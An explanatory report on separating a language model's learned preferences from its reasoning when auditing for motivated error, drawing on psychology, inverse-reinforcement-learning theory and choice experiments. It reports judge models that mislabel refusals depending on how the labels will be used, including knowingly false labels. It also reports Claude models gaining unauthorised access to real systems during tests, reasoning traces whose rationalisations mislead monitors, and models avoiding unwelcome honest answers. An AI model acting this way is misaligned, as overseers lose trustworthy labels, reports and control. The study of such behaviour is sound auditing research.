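# Separating a language model's learned preferences from its reasoning when auditing for motivated error

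## Preferences, reasoning traces and motivated errors: what the terms mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time, picking each fragment according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers first train it to predict large quantities of existing text. They then fine-tune it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many recent models also write out some working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers encourage this because it improves results, especially in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

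A learned preference is a stable tendency, acquired in training, to favour some outcomes or options over others, whether or not the developers wanted it. The term does not imply feelings or desires. Training can produce tendencies that nobody intended because the scores used in training capture what developers want only imperfectly. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) gives sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as one example. An auditor who finds a wrong answer may need to know whether a learned preference biased the answer or the model simply made a mistake.

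In a hypothetical case, a marketing manager instructs the company's assistant model to write two hundred fake customer reviews, and the assistant refuses. A second model, the judge, reads the conversation and must decide only whether the assistant followed the instruction of its operator, meaning whoever deploys the model and directs its work. The judge is also told in its prompt that developers will use "non-compliant" conversations as examples of what future models should not do. The correct label is "non-compliant", but the judge answers "compliant".

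*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which several of Anthropic's Claude models mislabelled refusals in much this way, and did this much less often when the researchers reversed the stated use of the label. Such labels matter because models now do much of the grading of other models. Judge models supply the reward signal in some training methods and monitor other models for suspicious actions, and a single label can decide whether a conversation enters a training set or reaches a human reviewer. A judge with a preference about refusals could therefore pass that preference on to the next model. The right fix also depends on the cause of the error. A clearer rubric may correct a misunderstanding, but it may do little if the judge understands the rubric and returns the wrong label anyway.

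### Three objects of an audit

The auditor in this case can examine three things. The learned preference is a disposition that shows only over many cases, as a referee's leaning towards the home side shows only over a season. The reasoning trace is text that anyone can read. The internal computation is the long series of arithmetic operations that produces both the trace and the label. Researchers can record its intermediate values, called activations, but they have to work out what these numbers mean.

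A reasoning trace is an output of the model, not necessarily a transcript of its computation, and training that scores only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the trace to be accurate. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, says traces sound like something a tutor might say to a student. A trace is faithful to the degree that it reports the factors that produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, an early paper on the problem by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, examined whether the stated reasoning explains how the model reached its answer. Researchers do not always check this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about 25% of the papers it reviewed explicitly treated chains of thought as a way of interpreting models. It recommends grounding explanations in the model's internals, for example by altering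 activations and observing what changes.

### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

The idea that a preference can bias reasoning comes from psychology. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the experimental evidence in people and defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". Kunda explicitly left open how the mind represents such motives, which makes her definition easier to apply to a machine.

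Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right conclusion, whatever it is, and tend to use the methods they think most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular conclusion and tend to use whichever facts and rules seem most likely to lead to it. They search memory for support and try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They adopt the conclusion if they succeed, but often have to give it up if they fail. They do not notice that their search was selective, which Kunda describes with a borrowed phrase, "illusion of objectivity."

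One experiment she describes shows both the bias and its limit. Participants who were about to play a history quiz saw a man get a perfect score. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected him as a partner, and they gave luck a larger role in performance. But even they rated him above average, because they could not ignore his score.

Kunda took seriously a rival explanation, raised by critics in the 1970s, that people may reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believed. A smoker who doubts a report on the dangers of smoking may already have thought smoking was fairly safe. In her own caffeine study, Kunda tried to control for prior beliefs. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found an article on its risks to women less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs,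 showed no such difference, and the women showed it only when the article described the risks as serious. The quiz experiment addresses the objection more directly, because the experimenters assigned the roles of partner and opponent at random. More generally, Kunda advised giving the same message to people with opposite goals, or giving people with the same goal messages with opposing conclusions.

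The same objection applies to the judge model. It may have learned in training that an assistant which refuses to commit fraud is following its instructions, properly understood. In that case, the verdict "compliant" expresses a prior belief and need not involve any preference about the outcome. Kunda's account also assumes a reasoner who does not realise that their reasoning is biased, and there is no agreed test of whether a model "realises" anything. The structure of her account still applies to models, in that a reasoner favours a conclusion, searches selectively for support, and is limited by what it can justify.

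### A faithful trace can still be motivated

Howe and Carroll adopt Kunda's concept of motivated reasoning and argue that it and faithfulness can each occur without the other. A trace is faithful if it matches the process behind it, and reasoning is motivated if that process leans towards a predetermined conclusion. In each cell of the table below, the hypothetical judge wrongly returns "compliant".

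| | Reasoning not bent by a preference | Reasoning bent by a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful trace | The judge takes the rubric to be about courtesy. Its trace reads "the assistant replied politely, so it complied", and this misreading did produce the label. | The judge favours refusals of fraud. Its trace reads "company policy forbids fraud, so the assistant followed its instructions", and this argument did produce the label. |
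| Unfaithful trace | The label comes from a shortcut: in the judge's training data, conversations with a friendly closing line were mostly compliant. The trace presents a point-by-point reading of the rubric. | The stated use of the label settles the verdict before the trace begins. The trace presents a point-by-point reading of the rubric and leaves out the training consequence. |

A faithful but motivated trace is hard to audit. Every step in it is one the judge took, and a reader who checks it line by line may find nothing false. Company policy may well forbid fraud, for instance. The fault is that the judge never considered the plain reading of the rubric, under which a refused order is an order not followed. The trace therefore gives the reader the same one-sided reasons that led the judge astray. Howe and Carroll observed this in a small monitor model, which caught some violations from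 the final answer alone but approved the same answers after reading the traces.

How cleanly the two properties separate depends on what a faithful trace must include. If it only has to record the steps taken, the example in the table is faithful. If it must include every factor that produced the answer, a trace that omits the judge's preference is at least partly unfaithful. To meet this stricter standard, the trace would need a line such as "this label would discourage refusals like this one, which counts in favour of the generous reading", which an auditor would be much more likely to catch. The two properties remain distinct under either standard, but under the stricter one motivated traces will often be unfaithful as well.

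Usage also varies in the literature. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, give models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They call a response "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it keeps a different answer. They focus on motivated responses whose traces rationalise the new answer without mentioning the hint, so their use of "motivated reasoning" is close to a form of unfaithfulness. A hint is also not quite the same as a preference. When the prompt attributes the hint to an expert, the hint is some evidence for the answer, and a model that follows it may simply be deferring to the expert.

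*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses "faithfulness" in yet another sense, to mean fidelity to the source or task the model was given. Its results are still relevant to the table, because models reached the same wrong output through quite different reasoning. GPT-4o most often failed by silently overriding the source. Claude usually wrote out a rationalisation for doing so, in 65.1% of cases overall and 96.7% on safety and social topics. The paper describes rationalised failures as the more dangerous kind, because a monitor sees reasoning that looks responsible even though the model has replaced its assigned task with a safety evaluation.

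### Motivated error and its neighbours

A motivated error is an error that occurs, or takes its direction, because of what the model favours, with the evidence held fixed. Suppose an auditor runs the judge many times on the same evidence, here the conversation and the rubric, and changes only the stated use of the label. Let *p* be the share of wrong labels when "non-compliant" conversations will serve as bad examples, and *q* the share when "compliant" ones will. If *p* is 0.60 and *q* is 0.10, the change in stated use accounts for a difference of 50 wrong labels per hundred. The auditor cannot tell from this difference which individual labels were affected. *q* is also not a clean measure of ordinary mistakes, because the reversed use may push the judge towards the correct label, so it is useful to add a run with no stated use.

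"Takes its direction" covers cases where a preference influences which way a judge errs, even if it doesn't make errors more frequent. A judge working from an ambiguous conversation will sometimes be wrong whatever it prefers. But if its doubtful verdicts are consistently the ones that preserve refusals, and they switch when the opposite verdict would preserve them, the preference is determining the direction of its errors.

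An ordinary mistake does not depend on how the label will be used. The judge that misreads the rubric as being about courtesy would return the same label whatever the developers planned to do with it. Ordinary mistakes can also be highly systematic, so a steady lean towards "compliant" is not enough to show that a preference is influencing the labels.

A judge gives a knowingly false answer when it works out that the refusal is "non-compliant" but outputs "compliant". Its reasoning about the conversation is sound, and only the reported label is wrong. Lynch and colleagues found such traces, including one in which Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the literal answer before returning the opposite label. In other traces, the judge reinterpreted the rubric so that refusing the operator counted as obeying some higher-level instruction, which is much closer to what Kunda described. The labels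 look identical in both cases, and both kinds of judge may respond to a change in the consequence.

The same difficulty arises outside controlled experiments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In its preliminary investigation, the company identified motivated reasoning as one of two main alignment failures. The models had at first been told that their environments were simulated, and they may have interpreted later evidence of a real internet connection to fit that belief. Anthropic had not yet established whether the models knowingly disregarded this evidence. If they did, "motivated reasoning" would be the wrong term for at least part of what happened.

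Deliberate underperformance means withholding effort or skill. The judge might assign labels at random so that the developers discard the whole batch. Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, rules out "secretly withholding full effort" on assigned tasks. A preference may motivate such behaviour, but it need not distort the judge's assessment of any particular conversation. Random labels would also produce errors in both directions, though a judge that sabotaged the task more carefully could avoid this pattern.

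Sycophancy is harder to distinguish from motivated error because it is also a learned tendency to favour something, in this case the user's apparent wish. A sycophantic judge returns "compliant" if the user requesting the label praises the assistant and "non-compliant" if the user complains about it, regardless of how the label will affect future models. An auditor therefore has to vary the user's opinion and the label's consequences separately.

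### What independence and entanglement would predict

The preference and the reasoning are independent to the extent that either can change without changing the other. An independent preference would change only the judge's final label, not its reading of the conversation. An auditor could then recover the correct verdict from the trace or the activations. Removing the preference, by further training or by steering (changing activations during a run), would restore the correct label without making the judge less capable at other work. Independence in this strict sense fits the knowingly false answer better than it fits motivated reasoning.

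An entangled preference would affect how the judge reads the conversation, including which passages it focuses on and which sense of "instruction" it adopts. The reasoning would change when the stated consequence changed, and the judge might not have formed a correct verdict that an auditor could recover. Training the preference away could alter how the judge reads unrelated conversations. Better reasoning might not help either, since a more capable judge can construct a more convincing justification. Kunda suspected that when people have a directional goal, also wanting to be accurate might similarly increase their bias, because they would put more effort into the justification. She noted that nobody had seriously tested this.

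Her point about limits also implies that a stricter rubric should reduce errors by a judge that needs a justification for its favoured label, because the rubric leaves less room to construct one. The rubric should make less difference if the judge knowingly returns a false label, since it then needs no justification.

Kunda suggested a possibility between the two extremes, in which a motive might only lead people to ask whether the conclusion they want is true. The ordinary habit of looking for confirming evidence would then bias their reasoning, just as it does when nothing is at stake. If a language model worked this way, its preference would affect only which question it asked, and an auditor might be able to remove the effect by changing the question put to the judge. The trace would still look biased from beginning to end. Kunda thought the evidence she had reviewed could not settle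 whether motives do more than this.

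## Theory: what behaviour alone can and cannot separate

Part of the difficulty Kunda faced is mathematical. A judge model's labels depend on both what it favours and how it reasons, and many combinations of the two give the same labels, so someone who sees only the labels cannot tell which combination produced them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this for agents in general, though they had people in mind, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were working on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer someone's reward function, a scoring of the actions open to them, from their behaviour. "Reward" here means what an agent favours, not the score that a training procedure gives to a model's answers.

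### Planners and rewards

In the formal set-up, a state is a situation the agent may face. A policy, π, lists the action the agent takes in every state. A reward function, *R*, gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner, *p*, is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. (Above, *p* stood for a share of wrong labels.) The planner covers everything that turns the agent's preferences into actions, including its false beliefs, biases and slips. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the observed behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

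Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer a large advantage by assuming that it already knows the whole policy, so that further watching can teach it nothing. Even then, the following holds:

For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and returns the policy π for every reward function. Because this planner produces π with any reward function, behaviour alone cannot rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after earlier theorems on the limits of optimisation without prior assumptions.

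If we don't know how rational an agent is, its rewards can remain ambiguous no matter how much we observe it. Other ambiguities in inferring rewards are milder. An observer can't detect whether every reward has been doubled, but this does no harm because doubling doesn't change which action is best. If the agent always acts optimally, observing it in enough different environments removes much of the remaining doubt.

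Acting on a guess about an agent's reward function can lead to high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward a policy actually earns. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy a helper follows, some reward function makes that policy's regret at least half the worst possible regret. Without further assumptions, the helper cannot rule out that reward function.

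Three compatible pairs exist for any policy, and the paper calls them degenerate:

- The indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere, (*p*_π, 0). The agent favours nothing and simply carries out π.
- The greedy planner with a tailored reward, (*p*_g, *R*_π). The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and *R*_π gives 1 to the action the agent in fact takes and 0 to all others. On this account the agent is perfectly rational and never makes a mistake.
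- The reversed greedy planner with the reversed reward, (−*p*_g, −*R*_π). This planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function penalises exactly what the agent does. The two reversals cancel out.

### Three accounts of one wrong label

The judge model from the earlier example illustrates these pairs. In both states, the assistant has refused to write fake reviews, and the judge returns "compliant" when the correct label is "non-compliant". The only difference is that the developers plan to use "non-compliant" conversations as bad examples in state A and "compliant" ones in state B.

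The illustration needs only two reward functions. The accuracy reward, *R*_acc, gives 1 for the label that is correct under the rubric and 0 for the other. The refusal reward, *R*_ref, gives 1 for the label that keeps the refusal out of the bad examples and 0 for the other. A further planner, *m*, replaces the rubric in state *s* with one about courtesy, producing state *s*′. In state *s*, *m*(*R*) is then the label that maximises *R*(*s*′, label).

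| Pair | Why the label in state A is "compliant" | Label in state B |
|---|---|---|
| (*m*, *R*_acc) | The judge favours accuracy but misreads the rubric, and the refusal was polite. | "compliant" |
| (*p*_g, *R*_ref) | The judge favours keeping refusals out of the bad examples, and this label does so. | "non-compliant" |
| (−*p*_g, −*R*_ref) | The judge favours putting refusals among the bad examples but always picks the label that serves this worst. | "non-compliant" |

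The label in state A fits all three pairs. Running the judge in state B as well may distinguish them, and the consequence tests later in this report rely on such comparisons. If the judge switches to "non-compliant" in state B, the steady misreading in the top row no longer fits.

A slightly different misreading, however, can produce the same two labels as a judge that favours refusals. Suppose a planner combined with *R*_acc reads the rubric as being about courtesy in state A but reads it correctly in state B. This is less contrived than it sounds, because the stated use of a label is some evidence of what it means. A judge told that "non-compliant" conversations will show future models what to avoid could reasonably infer that the developers did not intend the word to cover refusals to commit fraud. It would then be following what it believes the developers meant, without any preference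 about the outcome.

The reversed pair in the bottom row agrees with the pair above it in every state, so no label could eliminate it. Most auditors would rightly dismiss it as absurd, but they would be relying on a view about what minds or models are like that did not come from the labels.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest pair of preferences and reasoning that fits the behaviour does not get around the no-free-lunch problem here, although choosing the simplest explanation usually does in other kinds of inference.

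Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few extra lines of code, such as an instruction to ignore the input or to pick the highest number, so its complexity is close to the minimum possible.

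The pair that a sensible person would accept is probably much more complex. It has to specify how far each decision falls short of the agent's aims, and why. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and by how much. The policy itself contains none of this information. They offer the claim of greater complexity as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments about people, and it is less clear how complex the sensible account of a language model would be.

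The sign problem does not depend on the conjecture. For any pair (*p*, *R*), however sensible, the pair (−*p*, −*R*) gives the same behaviour and takes only a few more lines to specify. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that favours something from one that is averse to it but plans as if it favoured it.

There are some ways around this problem, but they help little. Complexity depends on the programming language, so one could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code, but this requires knowing the answer in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains if one counts running time as well as program length. It also remains if one requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, because one can mix degenerate solutions until they meet the requirement.

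They conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner, the reward function or both that no observation of behaviour could supply. A common one in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and their errors are random. This works for many tasks, but it leads to wrong inferences when people err systematically, because the program then treats a repeated mistake as a preference. Methods that fit utilities to a language model's choices also need some assumption of this kind.

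People often agree about what others want and when they make errors, even though the theorem applies to people too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people must share normative assumptions. An auditor who uses a judge's labels relies on the same assumptions, which may suit a language model less well than they suit a colleague.

### Prior beliefs and wishes in people

A similar problem arises in research on motivated reasoning in people. A Bayesian reasoner multiplies its prior odds for a claim by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two smokers both report odds of 4 to 1 that smoking is fairly safe. The first has no wish in the matter and holds those odds because of things he has read. The second has information that supports only even odds, but her wish multiplies any odds she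 arrives at by four. Both then read a study that is twice as probable if smoking is dangerous. His odds fall to 2 to 1. Her information now supports odds of 1 to 2, which her wish multiplies by four, so she also reports 2 to 1.

No study of behaviour alone can separate a directional motive from a different prior. Little (2021) proved this for a broader model of belief formation in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. Anyone with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a reasoner with no such motive who holds identical beliefs after any signal. Within that model, comparing how people from opposing parties respond to information therefore cannot detect motivated reasoning. Little also points out that a Bayesian explanation that fits the data is not meaningful evidence that motives are absent, a point that critics of the motivated-reasoning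 literature can easily overlook. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, one can move the motive from the reward function into the planner, as a belief, without changing any behaviour.

Random assignment solves part of this, since it makes the groups alike in their prior beliefs on average. But Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard randomised designs often fail to isolate political motivation. In outcome switching, participants read about identical research methods and learn that the study reached either a politically welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In party cues, they read identical information endorsed by either a welcome or an unwelcome source. Both designs can violate excludability, the requirement that the treatment affect the result only through the participant's motivation. Even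 without a political motive, a person who sincerely believes that a gun law reduced homicides has a reason to suspect the methods of a study that found otherwise.

The same criticism applies to the judge model. Changing the stated use of a label is also a treatment, and it may change both how the judge interprets the rubric and what it has reason to favour.

### Thaler's uninformative message

One way around the problem is to send people a message from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. Thaler (2020) built an experiment on this idea in *The Fake News Effect*. Participants first answered a factual question with their median estimate, the number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. For example, they were told that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008 and estimated the rate in 2016, at the end of the Obama presidency.

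Suppose a participant answers 50 and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below that. She then reads that the figure is greater than 50, and has to estimate the chance that this message came from True News, which is always right, rather than Fake News, which is always wrong. She should expect each source to send "greater than" half the time, so the message is no evidence about which one sent it.

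Thaler writes the participant's belief about the source as a sum of three terms, using the logarithm of the odds:

log odds after the message = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × (pull of the motive)

The number φ measures susceptibility to motivated reasoning and is zero for a Bayesian. The truth is equally likely to lie above or below the median, so the likelihood ratio of the two is 1 and its logarithm is zero. A Bayesian therefore trusts "greater than" and "less than" equally. So does someone who under-reacts to evidence in general or neglects base rates, because there is no evidence here to under-react to. A Republican who would like the murder rate to have risen under Obama should trust "greater than" more.

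Thaler ran this experiment in 2018 on an online labour platform, using nine political topics, and analysed the answers of 897 people who preferred one US party to the other. On average, they rated messages that favoured their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it (standard error 0.6). The effect was clear on eight of the nine topics individually and grew with partisanship. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. On political topics, participants also rated false messages about 6 points more likely to be true than true ones. Thaler had predicted this, reasoning that past motivated reasoning would already have pushed people's medians in the direction they favoured, so a false message would point further in that direction. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the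 main results.

The design still assumes that participants sincerely reported their median. They might have given their mean instead, but the effect was similar among those whose answer lay exactly midway between their upper and lower bounds. They might have been making political statements, but then their first guess would already have expressed their loyalty, and Thaler found that second guesses moved further in the party's direction. It is harder to exclude the possibility that the second screen made people think longer about a question they had answered hastily, which may have led them to views closer to their party's. Thaler notes that participants spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, which counts against one version of this explanation.

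The test also assumes that the motive is still acting when the message arrives. If a wish had already shaped the person's median and had no further effect, the person would pass as a Bayesian. Because φ appears only multiplied by the strength of the motive, the design also cannot distinguish a strong wish in a careful reasoner from a weak wish in a careless one.

It is unclear whether anyone has tried this on a language model. A search of preprints for the design found only Thaler's own paper, which is weak evidence either way. The procedure doesn't require a human participant. A judge could estimate how many conversations in a batch contain a refusal, then receive a message that the true number is higher or lower, from a tool that is either always right or always wrong. The main worry is that a model that answers "40" when asked for its median may give odds far from even when asked, in a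 fresh conversation, whether the number exceeds 40. The auditor would have to check this for every question, and include neutral questions to detect a general tendency to believe "higher" messages more than "lower" ones.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, regard Thaler's test as sharp but artificial, since real information rarely arrives in this form. They instead vary the order of information. A Bayesian reaches the same belief whichever of two facts comes first, whereas a motive can distort only the facts that a person meets after acquiring it. In their first study, American participants saw arguments about a ballot proposition and learned, before or after the arguments, which party's politicians supported it. Endorsements from their own party swayed them considerably, but no more when they came before the arguments than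 after. In the second study, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Support for the proposition was about 7% higher among those arguing in favour than among their opponents when they learned their side after reading the information, and nearly 12% higher when they learned it beforehand.

The first study is a warning because it also reproduced patterns that earlier researchers had often attributed to motivated reasoning, such as participants finding arguments more persuasive when they matched their prior view. An auditor could borrow the order test by telling the judge how the label will be used either before or after it reads the conversation. Order can matter for other reasons, such as people remembering items at the start and end of a list better, so the auditor would also need to move an irrelevant instruction in the same way for comparison.

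### What an auditor can add

The theorem is about recovering the one true pair of planner and reward, which an auditor does not always need. Anyone who can run the judge can find out whether its label changes when its stated use changes, because that is a fact about the policy. The decomposition matters when someone wants to change the planner or the reward alone and predict the result. A planner is defined for every reward function, but the auditor sees its output for only one. If the judge is a greedy planner with a refusal reward, replacing the reward with accuracy would correct the label. If it is a misreading planner that already favours accuracy, that replacement would change nothing.

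Auditors of language models also have sources of evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. Each of them brings in an assumption.

The easiest intervention is to change the stakes, which for a judge model means changing one sentence in the prompt about how the label will be used. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a test on people has to manipulate the motive itself, and that earlier work had not done this cleanly. The theorem already assumes that the auditor knows the complete policy, including its responses to the altered prompts, so the result of this test alone adds no information. It becomes informative if the auditor also assumes that the stated use affects the label only through the judge's preferences. This assumption is more plausible when the rubric explicitly defines "compliant", because the stated use then reveals less about what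 the word means. The judge must also believe that the stated use is real.

Inspecting the weights, the internal numbers fixed by training, gives an auditor evidence beyond behaviour. Two judges with the same policy can compute their labels differently, and the theorem does not rule out finding that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. If she wants to win, her program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. If she wants to lose, it might estimate that chance from Bob's confident manner and call if it is below one half. Both programs produce the same call, but reading the program would show which goal she has.

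It does so only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a language model's activations are unlabelled. A researcher who trains a probe to detect "the refusal will be punished" has chosen that label and must then show that the model uses the quantity in that role. Steering can help show this. This approach replaces the assumption about rationality that an observer of behaviour would need with an assumption about what internal states represent.

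The training record shows which answers earned high scores, and so suggests what a model might have come to favour. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar proposal about people, which explains human biases as good solutions to problems humans faced as they evolved. They object that this requires human goals to be roughly evolution's goals, "which is certainly not the case". The corresponding assumption is that a language model came to favour what its training scored highly, and sycophancy is one reason to doubt that this holds in general. The record also leaves unclear whether training changed what a model prefers or what it believes. If a judge model earned high scores for labelling refusals of fraud "compliant", it may have learned to prefer protecting refusals, or it may have learned that "compliant" covers them.

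Developers can also train a known preference into a copy of the model. In the notation above, this gives the auditor the planner's output for a second reward function, which observing the original model cannot provide. The comparison with the original assumes that the extra training changed only the reward function, but if preference and reasoning are entangled, it will have changed the planner too.

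## Choice experiments: measuring preferences and testing whether they affect work

The most direct way to find out what a language model favours is to ask it to choose between two outcomes, and repeat this for thousands of pairs. Researchers then fit an elicited utility, a numerical ranking of the outcomes, to the choices. This assumes the noisy rationality described earlier, meaning that the model usually picks what it prefers and errs at random. An auditor also needs to know whether the ranking still holds when the model has to act on its choice, and whether it affects the model's other work.

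### Fitting a utility to pairwise choices

Psychologists and economists have long fitted rankings of this kind to human choices. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *Utility Engineering*. They described pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and the model receiving a kayak, and asked which the model preferred. The choices formed fairly coherent rankings, more so in more capable models. Developers presumably never intended some of these preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

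The method uses a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that whenever the chooser considers outcome *i*, the utility it acts on is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². The chooser picks the outcome with the higher draw, which gives:

P(*i* over *j*) = Φ( (μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²) )

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If two outcomes have equal means, the probability of choosing either one is 50%. As the gap between the means grows relative to the noise, the probability of choosing the outcome with the higher mean approaches 100%. A fitting program searches for the means and variances that make the observed choices most probable.

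Suppose a model chooses A over B in 84% of trials and B over C in 69%, and the noise makes the denominator equal 1. Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(0.5) about 0.69, so A lies 1 unit above B, and B lies half a unit above C. Centred on zero, the utilities are 0.83 for A, −0.17 for B and −0.67 for C. These utilities also predict the result of a comparison that was not used to fit them. A lies 1.5 units above C, so the model should choose A over C about 93% of the time. If it chooses C half the time, no single ranking describes its choices well.

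Zhou and Ackerman (2026) applied this test on a large scale in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted rankings for seven models in each of four domains: saving people of different religions, saving animals, saving people of different countries, and enacting political policies. In each domain, they fitted the utilities to choices from 95% of the pairs and counted how often the resulting ranking predicted the choice in the other 5%. They presented every pair in both orders because many models lean towards whichever option comes first. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 over the 28 rankings and never fell below 0.889.

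However, many of these choices could be predicted by number alone. In three of the domains, the outcomes also differed in how many people or animals were saved, from 1 to 1,000 for religions, and the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with that number. Policies have no such number, and accuracy there still averaged 0.921, so the number saved can't fully explain the accuracy.

The scale also has no natural zero. In the ranking for GPT-5.4 mini, saving 60 humans scored +2.05, saving 60 giant pandas +1.70 and saving one cockroach −2.21. The negative score means only that saving the cockroach scored below the average of the animal outcomes, and the model might still prefer saving it to nothing happening.

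### Choosing a task and then doing it

In economics, a stated preference is what people report they would choose, and a revealed preference is what they choose when the choice has real consequences. The two often differ. Most studies of language models have measured stated preferences, since the models never receive the options they pick. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead gave 20 models from ten providers a choice between two tasks and required them to start work on the one they picked. They fitted the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Thurstonian model but uses a logistic curve, and reported the results as Elo scores, the scale used in chess. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 that a model picks the higher-scoring task.

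In one experiment, Wang and colleagues tested models for an aversion to tedium. Models chose between a short version of a task and one exactly twice as long. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically, writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of task at the same output length, because a model might just favour short answers. Models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This difference increased with general capability among the nine models that always reason before answering (correlation 0.83), and less clearly among the nine that did not reason (0.58, *p* = 0.10).

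A model that training had made careful about errors might make the same choices even if it had no aversion to tedium. A list of 160 temperature conversions has twice as many chances for a mistake as a list of 80, while a longer list of jokes can't be wrong in the same way.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write the others, working backwards from what models produce when told to write whatever they like. Of 400 such essays, 84% were "contemplative". Nearly every model preferred the resulting "leisure" questions to every category of question that people had asked, often by hundreds of Elo points. Some of this preference may come from the wording, because models also preferred well-written questions in general, and the leisure questions were the only category written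 by a language model.

The finding closest to motivated error is that models avoid questions when the asker is likely to dislike an honest answer. Wang and colleagues had each question labelled for this likelihood. A high rating lowered a question's score by 310 points with its other features held constant, so a model would pick it only about 14% of the time against a similar question at the reference level. All 20 models showed a strong aversion to such questions. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy because they think models no longer flatter users openly but avoid questions where honesty would be unwelcome.

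That goes a little beyond the evidence. The experiment measured which questions the models picked, and an auditor would also want to know whether their answers were less honest when they could not choose the question. A model could avoid unwelcome truths when it has an alternative and still tell them plainly when asked. The labels are also uncertain, because they came from the tested models, which agreed with one another only moderately.

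How much the requirement to do the chosen task adds is also debatable. Real stakes give people a reason to report their preferences truthfully. Wang and colleagues argue that their design works the same way because the choice has a consequence for the model. But this consequence gives the model a reason to choose truthfully only if the model favours doing some tasks over others, which is what the experiment set out to establish. The design does show that the choices can determine what work gets done and are more than answers to a hypothetical question.

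### Separating beliefs from costs in medical decisions

Neither kind of experiment distinguishes a model's preferences from its beliefs. If a model diagnoses an illness on weak evidence, it may consider a missed illness much worse than a false alarm, or it may have overestimated the probability of illness. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by asking for the belief and the decision in different prompts.

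They gave four models descriptions of patients from four medical settings, including heart disease and fever in children. In one prompt the model reported the probability that the patient had the condition. In another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred the decision. Yamin and colleagues assumed that the model chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, with some random noise. If *p* is the probability of illness, the expected costs are:

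- diagnose: (1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive
- rule out: *p* × cost of a false negative
- defer: a fixed cost

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for a deferral. When the probability of illness, *p*, is 0.1, ruling out the illness has the lowest expected penalty, 0.4. At *p* = 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing and 1.2 for ruling out, so the model should defer. At *p* = 0.6, diagnosing has the lowest expected penalty, 0.4. A fitting program can estimate the penalties from the model's reported probabilities and decisions. Only the ratios between penalties are meaningful, because doubling every penalty along with the noise in the model's choices leaves the predicted decisions unchanged.

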